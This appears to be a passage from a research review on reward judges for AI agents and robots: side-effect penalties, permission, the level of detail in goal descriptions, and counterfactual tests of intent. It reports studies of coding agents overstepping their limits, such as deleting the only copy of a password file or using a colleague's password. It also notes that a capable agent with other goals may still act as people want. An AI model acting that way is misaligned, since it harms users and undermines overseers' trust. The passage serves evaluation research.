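With 15 cases across three conditions, each average depends on a handful of videos. The set-up also put two of the other models at a disadvantage. The researchers rescaled TOPReward's scores so that the lowest in each video became 0 and the highest became 100, so any variation would take it to 100 at some point, even for an unrelated task. Robo-Dopamine needs a picture of the goal, and they gave it the last frame of the video, whatever that showed. VLAC's perfect result on unrelated tasks is also weak evidence, since its score ended at −63.8 even when the instruction was correct.

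Zhang and colleagues created the cases with extra steps by keeping the video and deleting steps from the instruction. Only ProgressCompass reached 100. Full marks are reasonable for a measure of progress if the extra steps leave the requested result intact, because the robot completed everything in the shortened instruction. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a robot moves red blocks to a green mat and then back. If the instruction left out the return, the video would end with no blocks on the mat, and full marks would be wrong. Another task is to press a button eight times. If someone had asked for six presses, the last two could easily spoil the result.

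The extra steps in this test were also fairly benign, because each came from an instruction that someone had written for the robot. None was comparable to buying unwanted insurance, and ProgressCompass could miss a step like that. It plans only the steps that the instruction requires, confirms them all, checks that it hasn't left one out, and stops. If the robot put the mug in the sink and then smashed a plate, the score would stay at 100.

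So 100 can mean that the requested work is complete, but it shouldn't be the whole reward.

### Scoring side effects separately

The Universal Verifier, from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), gives each trajectory two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right, the process score can be 1 while the outcome is 0.

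After scoring the trajectory against its rubric, the verifier checks it separately for unrequested actions with lasting effects, since nobody can list them all beforehand. Such an action almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it takes only some points off the process score, depending on how serious it is.

In one example, the user wanted to compare delivery options for a coolant sensor on two shopping sites, and the agent added the sensor to the cart. A user could undo this in seconds, so an outcome score of 0 seems harsh if the agent also compared the options correctly. Buying an unrequested warranty would also get a 0, although it is much worse. Only the process score can distinguish the two, so a training program that used only the outcome score would treat them as equally bad.

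The verifier's scores also depend on what the user allowed. An agent that stops at the checkout because it has no permission to buy succeeds on both scores, but one that has permission and stops anyway fails on both, even though the final screenshot could be identical.

The researchers compared the verifier's outcome scores with human labels on two sets of trajectories, one labelled in-house and the other by outside annotators. WebJudge and WebVoyager are older judges for web tasks.

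| Judge | Failures passed, in-house set (140) | Successes rejected, in-house set | Failures passed, outside set (106) | Successes rejected, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |

The Universal Verifier passes far fewer failures but rejects almost a third of the successes. Part of its advantage comes from a newer model. When WebVoyager used the same model, GPT-5.2, it passed only 10% of the failures in the in-house set, although it rejected 44% of the successes.

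Annotators agreed less on the process score than on the outcome score. In the outside set, the kappa between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The verifier's agreement with the annotators was similar, at 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process.

These figures are weak evidence about side effects, because side effects were rare. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier found between 0.2 and 2 per 100 trajectories. The in-house set came from an agent and benchmark with a rate of about 1 per 100, so its 140 trajectories may have contained only one or two, and a judge that missed every side effect would have scored almost as well.

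### Rewarding the outcome and penalising the path

A separate penalty is useful in training when every attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts the Edinburgh task eight times, buying a train ticket every time and insurance as well in three of the attempts. If the reward depends only on the ticket, every attempt scores 1 and GRPO gets no training signal. Subtracting 0.4 from each attempt that included insurance lowers the average to 0.85, which puts the five attempts without insurance above average and the other three below it.

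*RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) uses fixed rules to supply this penalty. A program checks every action against rules such as "don't repeat a request that someone has just refused". The penalty applies only to the action that breaks a rule, not to the whole attempt, so penalizing the insurance purchase doesn't also penalize the ticket purchase. An action that meets a requirement, such as checking something before changing it, earns a small credit. The method keeps the outcome reward.

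The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Task success | Violations per attempt | Productive actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome reward only | 12.2% | 3.71 | about 4 |
| outcome reward and path penalty | 9.7% | 0.66 | about 13 |

The difference in success is within the variation between runs, but violations fell by more than four-fifths, and not because the agent did less. However, about nine in ten attempts failed under both kinds of training, so the result is mostly about harm done during failed attempts. Some simpler simulated tasks are closer to the problem of over-achievement. In these, agents trained on the outcome alone usually succeeded but broke rules in nearly every attempt. Adding the penalty, along with credits for good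 actions and some demonstrations, removed almost all the violations and kept success high.

A penalty can't replace the outcome reward. When Li and Shi trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty for errors, its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. Likewise, a robot that loses reward for every spoon it knocks over and gains none for moving the mug should stay still.

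Fixed rules also have limits. In simulated airline customer service, rules could specify which changes to a booking were allowed, but not which of those the customer wanted. Training with these rules never did better on average than training on the outcome alone.

A language model can be good at detecting unwanted actions and still provide a poor training reward. In the airline tests, a model judging its own attempts was much better than the rules at predicting failures that broke no rule, with a detection score of 0.63 compared with 0.23. But when its judgements were used as the training reward, the agent's average success reward fell from 0.01 to 0.00, while training on the outcome raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. In another test, the model caught every violation and only about 6% of its alarms were false, yet training on its penalties left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for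 fixed rules. Li and Shi attribute this to the false alarms. The judges were the same small models being trained, so a stronger, separate judge might do better.

### Permission and cost

Two identical actions can deserve different scores if the user permitted only one of them. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy a folder. Two of the five files are rubbish. A third, ".env.old", looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown deleted it, but a check for the requested result would have passed them because they had tidied the folder.

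The paper defines an action as overeager if it meets two conditions:

- It is outside the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly.
- It changes something, or reads sensitive data.

A judge can establish the second condition from a log of the agent's commands, but the first depends on what the user meant. Benchmark designers can list the authorised actions in advance, but a judge in ordinary use usually has no such list.

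Permission also affects what agents do. Qu and colleagues wrote each task in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Removing that statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Asking before continuing also helped. OpenHands, which does this, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5% depending on the model, while three more permissive products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%.

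A judge therefore needs to read any standing rules and the conversation that preceded the trajectory. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives its judge the earlier part of a real coding session for this reason, and tells it to score only what the agent does afterwards. In one scenario, the agent has to upload some code, but the system rejects its password, and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model. The same commands would have been acceptable if the colleague had agreed to share it.

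Lim and Neo also score separately, from 1 to 10, how far an action went beyond the user's request and how much it mattered. Checking return times goes beyond the request but has almost no consequence, while deleting one file too many may go only slightly beyond a request to tidy up and still do enormous damage. The three models they tested had average overeagerness scores between 1.38 and 1.53, but about 70% of the sessions received the lowest possible score, so these averages mostly reflect harmless sessions and can hide a few bad ones.

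The record often doesn't show how much harm the agent did, either. The video of the mug shows the tap running but not whether the sink is plugged, so the water may flood the kitchen or only go to waste in a small amount. The log of the tidied folder shows the agent deleting ".env.old", but not whether another copy exists.

One way to combine these considerations is to start with the reward for the instruction and subtract the expected cost of each unrequested effect:

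r = S(g, τ) − Σ (1 − p(e)) c(e), summed over the unrequested effects e.

Here S is 1 if the trajectory τ fulfils the instruction g and 0 if it doesn't, p(e) is the probability that the person would approve of the effect e, and c(e) is the penalty if they wouldn't. Checking return times incurs no penalty, so that agent keeps its reward of 1. If there is a 20% chance that the person would want the insurance, and the penalty for an unwanted policy is 0.5, the agent that bought it gets 0.6. Buying the earliest ticket adds no separate effect, but it can still be a bad choice if that train leaves at five in the morning and costs twice as much as the next one. The sum should then include the price difference.

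The expected loss from an extra action can be large even when the person would probably approve of it. If tidying the folder is worth 1, losing ".env.old" when someone needs it is a loss of 100, and there is a 95% chance that nobody needs it, then deleting the file has an expected loss of 5 and the total reward is −4. With a backup, the expected loss would be close to zero and the reward close to 1.

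A judge can describe an effect from the trajectory, but it has to get p and c from elsewhere, such as a spending limit, a list of protected files or a question to the user. The inferred goal doesn't provide them. For example, "Tidy the folder and delete the old settings file" is an accurate description whether or not the file was the last copy.

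## At what level of detail should the goal be described?

Four descriptions of what the agent did in the same few seconds are all true: it ran a command, deleted a file, tidied the folder and destroyed the only copy of some passwords. "Tidy the folder" is close to the instruction and "run a command" is far from it, so a goal-inference reward depends on which description the judge gives.

### The man at the pump

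Philosophers of action have worked on this problem since the 1950s. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down on a pump handle. He is also pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. In Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The same behaviour can therefore be intentional under one description, such as turning on the light, and not under another, such as alerting the prowler.

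For Anscombe, an action is intentional under a description if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it under that description. The question still applies if the agent answers "For no particular reason", but not if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that".

Asking "Why?" repeatedly also puts the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the household. Each answer gives the intention behind the previous step. For the robot, the order might be closing the gripper, holding the mug, then putting it in the sink. Knocking the spoon to the floor isn't part of this order, because none of the robot's other actions were meant to knock it down.

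The method only works if the agent can answer questions. Anscombe holds that people can usually say what they are doing without observing themselves, but a judge has to rely on observation. If the man knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job, his answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional for Anscombe, even though his arm may move exactly as a poisoner's would. The answers can also refer to future events, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a recording of someone pumping water doesn't show what later happens to the household. A language-model agent can write down its reasons, but they may be wrong.

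Another of Anscombe's examples compares a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows him round the shop. If the man doesn't buy the butter on his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective lists butter that the man didn't buy, the mistake is in the detective's list. An instruction is like the shopping list, and a judge's description is like the detective's. A goal-inference reward compares the instruction with the description without checking the description against what the robot did, so a low score doesn't show whether the robot or the judge made the mistake.

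A low-level description can also omit the most important part of an action. In 1956 Anscombe opposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman over the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts one defence she rejected, that Truman had merely signed a piece of paper. Saying "the agent ran a command" similarly leaves out the lost passwords.

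People don't keep to one level either. According to psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's 1987 action identification theory, people tend to think of their actions in terms of purposes, and turn to the details when an action becomes difficult. In an experiment from *The Emergence of Action*, some participants drank coffee from unwieldy cups, which made them think about the details of drinking. They were then more willing than people with normal cups to accept a suggestion that drinking coffee was a way of seeking or avoiding stimulation, and they turned background music up or down to match. If language models are similar, a judge that has just described a video in fine detail may be especially likely to accept a suggested purpose.

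### Two scales

Asking "why?" leads from means to ends. Descriptions of a goal also differ in how specific they are, and making one more or less specific requires a different question.

| | From means to ends | From specific to general |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | grip the mug | put the red mug in the sink |
| Middle | put the mug in the sink | put a mug in the sink |
| Highest | do the washing-up | put something in the sink |
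| Question that moves up | Why? | Would another one have done? |

On the second scale, achieving each goal also achieves the one below it in the table, so a robot that puts the red mug in the sink achieves all three. This isn't guaranteed on the first scale, because a robot can grip a mug and then drop it, or put it in the sink and never wash it. A judge that chooses too high a level on the first scale may therefore name something that hasn't happened. If it chooses too high a level on the second, its answer is still true but leaves out details that the instruction may have required.

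The models that Berkovitch and colleagues tested sometimes described the goal too specifically or too generally, and sometimes named a means instead of an end.

The second scale also branches. "Lift a yellow banana" can become "lift a banana" or "lift something yellow". Neither is more general than the other, because some bananas are green and other things are yellow. A judge that leaves out a detail therefore has to choose which one.

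### Choosing a branch with the prompt

Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, chose the level of detail by changing the question they asked Flamingo, a vision-language model with 80 billion parameters. They told an agent in a simulated house to "lift an object" about 10,000 times, in a room with five randomly coloured objects. Flamingo then labelled the last image of each attempt.

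The researchers asked Flamingo "What is this object?" for one set of labels and "What color is this object?" for another. They turned the answers into instructions, such as "Lift a plane", and trained a separate agent on each set to imitate the recorded attempts.

| Instructions in the test | Success before | With Flamingo's labels | With perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| object names | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
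| colours | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |

Chance performance was about 20%. Training on the same recordings produced two different skills, depending on the question. Neither set of labels was closer to the agent's goal, because the agent had been instructed to lift any object.

More abstract categories needed examples. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, Flamingo often labelled food as a toy, or as both, because the simulated items looked like toy food. The trained agent's success rate was 60.8%, rising to 82.8% when the prompt included labelled images of two foods and two toys. Flamingo could also label objects by an invented person's preferences. The success rate was 76.7% when the person liked food and disliked toys, but 64.2% when the preferences did not follow those categories.

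Labels at an unexpected level of detail did less harm than wrong labels at the expected level. In a test with ten objects, 54.7% of Flamingo's labels contained the name used in the instructions. Adding 32 examples to the prompt raised that share to 77.2%, but the trained agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without examples, many of the failed labels named none of the ten objects, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket. With examples, Flamingo tended to guess one of the ten names when its confidence was low, so the agent learned wrong meanings. Discarding the half of these labels with the lowest confidence raised the success rate to 78.6%.

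That tolerance for odd labels applies only to training data. A goal-inference reward would give "lift a ping pong paddle" a lower score when the reference label is "lift a racket", unless the two were counted as equivalent.

The question can reveal the instruction, as an object list can. Using the same question for every task prevents this, but that question suits only some of the tasks.

### Describing the route

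Sumers and colleagues labelled only the last image, which is enough for lifting an object. An instruction for walking through a building may specify the route as well as the destination, and two routes to the same kitchen end with the same view. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, therefore relabel the whole path. Their method, Φ-Nav, has three stages:

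1. The agent explores a simulated building, partly following its own choices, and learns from an expert's correct action at each step.
2. A vision-language model watches the path the agent took and writes an instruction for it. The prompt includes a human-written instruction with its own path, as a model of tone, structure and level of detail.
3. The agent learns to imitate its own path as a response to the new instruction.

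The total training loss is

L = L(expert) + λ L(hindsight),

where λ measures how well the new instruction fits the video. It averages two similarity scores, one between the whole video and the whole instruction, and one between individual frames and the landmarks that the instruction names. A path that ended at a kitchen counter, with a large mirror along the way, got a λ of 0.53. A path without distinctive landmarks got 0.22, so its instruction had less influence on the policy.

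On R2R-CE, a navigation benchmark with instructions averaging 32 words, Φ-Nav raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. On RxR-CE, where instructions average about 120 words, it raised success by only 1.0 percentage point, to 55.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that accurate instructions are harder to write when the paths are longer and the descriptions more detailed. Setting λ to 1 for every path reduced success on R2R-CE to 58.6%, which is further evidence that some of the new instructions were unreliable.

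The human example helped too. Without it, a score that combines success with how direct the path was fell from 52.7 to 50.6. A blind judge could use the same technique, because an instruction from another task shows how detailed the answer should be without revealing it.

### Keeping the instruction and adding detail

A detailed description can also obscure the overall task. *See Less, Specify More* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) keeps the original instruction and adds details beneath it. A vision-language model is given the instruction and some frames from a successful demonstration. It describes how the robot did the task, such as which side it approached from, and divides the demonstration into short steps. During training, the policy receives the original instruction together with the current step. After training, another vision-language model supplies the steps.

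The second part of the method, a "visual budget", trains the policy to act on a small part of each image. Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on simulated tasks with changed objects, positions, wording or goals. The table gives average success rates on two sets of tasks, one varying the goal and the other the object.

| What the policy is told | Goal set, no budget | Goal set, with budget | Object set, no budget | Object set, with budget |
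|---|---|---|---|---|
| original instruction | 57.8% | 62.5% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| detailed steps | 37.8% | 35.0% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| both | 37.9% | 70.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% |

On the goal set, replacing the instruction with detailed steps hurt performance a lot. Adding the instruction back made almost no difference without the visual budget, but a large difference with it. On the object set without the budget, the steps alone did better than the steps and instruction together. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy needs both parts of the method. The results fit that conclusion, but the case for keeping the instruction depends heavily on the visual budget, and it isn't obvious why.

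On eight tasks with two real robots, the full method raised the average success rate from 54.2% to 79.0% on individual steps and from 23% to 63% on whole tasks, though each task had only six or ten trials. On another simulated benchmark, CALVIN, Wu and colleagues used the language part alone, and the average number of tasks completed in a row rose only from 3.92 to 3.95.

### Scoring a description that is partly right

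Cohen and colleagues give three criteria for a good description of a user's intent. It is faithful if it includes only things that occur in the trajectory, comprehensive if it gives all the information about the intent that someone would need to re-enact the trajectory, and relevant if it includes nothing beyond that.

BiFact compares an inferred goal with the true goal by using a language model to split each into separate facts. For example, "book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday" contains three facts: a flight, the destination and the day. Precision is the share of inferred facts that appear in the true goal, recall is the share of true facts that appear in the inferred goal, and F1 combines the two.

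| Inferred goal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| book a flight to Los Angeles | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| book a window seat on the 9 a.m. flight to Los Angeles on Friday | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| book a flight to Los Angeles on Saturday | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Low precision with perfect recall shows that the description is too specific, and the reverse shows that it is too general. A single F1 score does not distinguish the two errors. It also gives the Saturday flight 0.67, although the booking may be useless. As with word overlap, enough extra detail can make a correct description score lower than a wrong one. With four extra details, the Friday flight would score 0.60.

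Cohen and colleagues designed a two-stage method to help small models meet their criteria. The first stage summarises each step the user took. Short summaries left out crucial details, while full ones that included the user's intent were too speculative. The researchers solved this by giving the model a separate field for "speculative intent" and discarding its contents. The second stage combines the summaries into one goal.

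With Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, the method reached an F1 of 0.752 on web recordings, compared with 0.659 for the same model with a single prompt. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 with a single prompt. The method's lead of 0.022 over the larger model is small, since repeated scoring gave a standard deviation of 0.016. On Android recordings, the method with Flash 8B scored about the same as Pro with a single prompt.

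The training labels also affected the level of detail. Some of the original goals included details missing from the summaries, so a model trained on them learned to invent details. Removing the unsupported details from the labels raised precision from 0.756 to 0.814 and lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746. Even with this correction, the first stage lost 16% of the true facts, and the second lost 18% of what remained.

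The "comprehensive" criterion is biased towards detail, because someone re-enacting a flight booking needs to know which flight to choose, even if the user would have taken any flight that day. The judge still has to decide which of the user's choices were part of the intent.

### Is there a right level?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One definition they criticise comes from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), who consider a decision directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. For example, if a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards some cheese, we can predict its movements by assuming it wants the cheese.

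However, someone has to specify the goal first. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want to eat now or claim the cheese for later. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal with conditions p₁, …, pₙ from one that adds another condition, pₙ₊₁. Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions precise enough to do this would be impractical outside toy examples. They conclude that a measurement describes how well a chosen model fits the agent, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context.

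They don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the tasks were simple classification problems and the classifier saw only raw weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model's activations, but they reconstructed the model's beliefs about the grid, not its goal.

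*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that measuring an agent against stated candidate goals at least makes the interpretation explicit. It accepts that a good fit shows only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising an objective, not that the objective is the agent's own.

A stronger reply is that a description is right if it predicts what the agent would do next, including when circumstances change. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions then have answers. If someone replaces the cheese with another piece and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse didn't want only the first piece. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) notes that goal-directed agents reach their goals from many starting points and can usually get round obstacles. "Move the arm 40 centimetres to the left" may predict the robot's next second of movement very well, but if someone moves the mug,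 that description fails, while "Put the mug in the sink" still predicts what the robot will do.

The same test applies to higher-level goals. If a pan is blocking the sink, a robot whose goal is to clear the table might leave the mug on the draining board, while one whose goal is to wash the mug might move the pan.

The level that predicts best depends on what is being predicted, though. The description of the arm's movement is better for predicting the next second, while the description of the mug is better for predicting what happens after a disturbance. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the choice depends on what the observer wants to know. But the choice of goal isn't arbitrary, because once the observer has chosen the situations that matter, a description can predict them wrongly. If two descriptions make the same predictions in all those situations, a reward should treat them as the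 same goal.

A single trajectory doesn't include the changed situations, which is the harder problem. Arghal and colleagues add that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of an agent's goals as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent with other goals may still find it useful to do what people want.

When the goal description is used to compute a reward, the person who wrote the instruction has already chosen the level of detail. "Put the mug in the sink" doesn't mention colour, so the robot's score shouldn't depend on whether it wanted the red mug or any mug. A blind judge can learn the usual level of detail from other instructions in the training set, but it will then tend to leave out the colour when a rare instruction specifies one.

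## Can comparison with other trajectories settle the goal?

Two goals that fit the same trajectory usually call for different actions in some other situation. To find out whether the robot meant to run the water, someone could change the kitchen, repeat the instruction and see what the robot does.

### Three changes to the kitchen

The table lists predictions of what a competent robot would do in three altered kitchens, depending on its goal. In the original video, the robot achieved three of these goals and may have been starting on the fourth, washing the mug.

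| Goal | Spoon removed | Mug starts in the sink | Water cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the mug in the sink | same as before | does nothing | same as before |
| put the mug in the sink and run the water | same as before | turns on the tap | puts the mug in the sink and keeps trying the tap |
| wash the mug | same as before | turns on the tap and washes the mug | looks for water elsewhere or gives up |
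| knock a spoon to the floor | looks for a spoon | knocks the spoon down | knocks the spoon down |

Changing the scene helps separate two goals only if the robot would act differently under each. Removing the spoon tests whether the robot wanted to knock it down, but not whether the tap was part of its goal. Starting with the mug in the sink tests the tap better, because a robot that only wanted the mug there would have nothing left to do. Cutting off the water also helps, since a robot that had brushed the lever by accident would have no reason to try it again. Testing whether the robot wanted the red mug in particular would require a different change, putting a blue mug next to it.

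Suppose the mug starts in the sink. A robot that wants running water turns on the tap in 90% of runs, and one that only wants the mug in the sink does so by accident in 5%. If the robot turns on the tap, the odds that it wanted the water rise by a factor of 18 (0.90/0.05). If it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 9.5 (0.95/0.10).

These figures depend on the robot responding sensibly to the change. A half-trained robot might open the cupboard even with the mug already in the sink, because it has learned a sequence of movements that starts that way.

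### The ball and the teddy

Psychologists have long used altered scenes to study how infants understand actions. In Woodward's experiment (1998), which Butterfill describes, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys, such as a teddy and a ball. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In one test the hand followed its old path and took the other toy, and in the other it followed a new path to the same toy. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them, and both 6- and 9-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy. The 9-month-olds didn't show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

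*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* replicated the effect. Infants looked for an average of 9.57 seconds when the agent went to a new toy and 7.30 seconds when it took a new path to the old one. Nineteen of the 24 infants looked longer when the agent went to the new toy.

Before the swap, the hand's movement fits both "take the teddy" and "reach to the left". After the swap, the two goals require different movements. The infants also had more evidence than a judge with one video, because they saw the action repeatedly before the test, as *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* explains.

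Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who picks one object over another may want the chosen object or may be avoiding the other. If someone takes a teddy instead of a ball, swapping the toys' positions can't separate these explanations, but replacing the ball with a third toy could. Someone who wants the teddy should still take it, while someone who was avoiding the ball has no reason to prefer either toy.

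Butterfill also suggests that the infants may have tracked only the target of the action, the teddy, and not the whole goal. A hand might grasp a teddy or push it away, and the swap doesn't test whether infants can tell these apart. Older infants may be able to make such distinctions. In another study he discusses, 9-month-olds responded differently when an adult offered a ball but accidentally dropped it than when the adult teasingly pulled it back, but 6-month-olds did not. A judge could similarly establish that the mug was the robot's target without learning whether the robot meant to wash it.

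### Would the agent have acted the same?

Changing the scene can also show whether an agent wanted a particular result. In the earlier snowy garden example, someone who wanted to reach the shed would still cross the garden on a day without snow, but someone who wanted to leave footprints would not.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, turned this idea into a formal test. They represent a decision as a network that links the agent's choices to their effects and to how much the agent values those effects. The test has three steps:

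1. Find the plan with the highest expected value for the agent, and predict its effects.
2. Remove one or more of these effects from the network, and find the best plan again.
3. If the best plan has changed, the agent intended those effects. If it hasn't, they were side effects.

The definition also requires the set of removed effects to be as small as possible, so that it doesn't include irrelevant ones.

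The main examples are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, an agent diverts it to a side track, where it kills one person. Removing that death from the network doesn't change the agent's best plan, so the death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. The agent now intends the trolley to hit that person, because the plan wouldn't work otherwise, but still doesn't intend the death.

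Applying the test requires knowing what the agent values, and one action may not reveal that. An agent who diverts the trolley might want to save the five or to kill the one. The test identifies what each agent would intend, but both throw the switch. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add a prior over what agents value, including a low probability that someone wants the people on the tracks to die.

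They compared this model's predictions with the judgements of 100 people, who read about 11 arrangements of strangers and the agent's brother on two tracks. In every case, people were more likely to infer that the agent acted to save the people on one track than to kill those on the other, although the action had both effects. The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. This is good evidence about how people judge intentions, but the participants were told the layout and who was on each track, whereas a judge watching a robot has to work out the equivalent facts.

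The test also leaves out backup plans, because it uses only the best outcome the agent could foresee. Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's related 2018 definition because it can imply that an agent intended an outcome it had no power to influence.

### One video, several instructions

Machine-learning researchers have mostly used comparisons to train judges. Lee and colleagues pair a video of a success with different instructions. A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model proposes instructions that the same behaviour would fulfil only partly or not at all. Another model checks the results and rejects unsuitable ones. One video shows a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. This would count as partial progress on an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, but as no success on an instruction to clean the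 pot.

Lee and colleagues also keep the instruction and cut the video short. The judge then has to learn how much of the task the robot has completed, as well as which task it was doing.

A judge with 4 billion parameters had an average error of 0.845 on the five-point scale when its training data included these examples, and 1.450 when it didn't. Leaving out only the shortened videos gave an error of 1.075. But the test set included examples made in the same way, which favours the judge trained on them. On a subset of the test with naturally occurring failures, the error was 0.806 with the altered examples and 0.797 without them. Both judges had trained on other natural failures from the same source, so the altered examples may still help where such data is unavailable.

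An 8-billion-parameter version also provided rewards for training a real robot, and Lee and colleagues measured success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| trained judge | 50% | 80% |
| person | 75% | 90% |

These results show that the judge's scores can be useful, though they don't isolate the benefit of changing the instructions. The method trains the judge to score the same movements differently depending on the instructions, as a direct verifier must, but it doesn't require the judge to infer a goal.

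### Two videos, one instruction

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, give a judge two videos and one instruction, and train it to predict which video fulfils the instruction better. This lets the judge learn from failed attempts without anyone having to decide exactly how far each one got. They build three kinds of pairs:

- a successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same task
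- attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them
- a successful attempt and an altered version in which part of the video plays backwards

Each video has eight frames, so the judge can't use length as a clue to quality. If the judge gives the first video a probability p of being better, the loss is −log p when the first video is better and −log(1 − p) when it isn't. The judge also learns to estimate progress in a single video, so it can provide rewards without a second one.

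The researchers tested how well the judge's scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used new videos from three institutions, some of which showed robots that were not in the training data. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Training | Rank correlation | Average score difference between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
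| progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement came before the judge was given any real failures, so comparisons between different tasks and with reversed videos were already useful. Adding recorded failures then raised the correlation by 0.10.

Liang and colleagues also used their judge to train a real robot. Its success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when it trained on scores from Lee and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge. Liang and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter judge often gave the full score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so changing the instruction during its training had not reliably taught it to check which object the instruction named.

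Comparing two videos can also make a relevant difference easier to notice. If both attempts end with the mug in the sink but the tap is running in only one, a judge that sees both may be more likely to mention the water. The judge would still have to decide whether the person wanted the tap on.

### Competing descriptions

An older approach keeps one image and compares several descriptions of it. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a type of model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. If s(o, g) is the similarity between image o and goal g, the goal's share of the total is

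p(g | o) = exp(s(o, g)/T) / Σ exp(s(o, g′)/T), summed over the listed goals g′.

T controls how strongly the highest similarity dominates. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p(g | o) exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The alternatives come from other tasks possible in the same environment.

Baumli and colleagues tested this in a simulated house and on an emulated Android device. Agents trained only on CLIP's rewards also improved on the true rewards, although a gap remained between the two. Larger models gave more accurate rewards. For opening apps, prompts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than prompts that described the action, perhaps because they resemble the captions CLIP learned from.

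The formula divides a total of 1 among the descriptions, but several can be true at once. Suppose "a mug in the sink" has a similarity of 0.30 and "a mug on the counter" has 0.24. With T = 0.02, the sink description gets a share of 0.95. Adding "a running tap" to the list, also with a similarity of 0.30, lowers that share to 0.49. At a threshold of 0.8, the reward would drop from 1 to 0, although the mug is still in the sink. The list works best when at most one of its descriptions is true of any image.

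### One scene, several instructions

A successful attempt may not even show that the robot used its instruction. In February 2026, Fang, Feng and colleagues tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by giving robot policies new instructions in familiar simulated scenes. Each scene allowed several tasks, but the policies had been trained mostly on one or a few of them.

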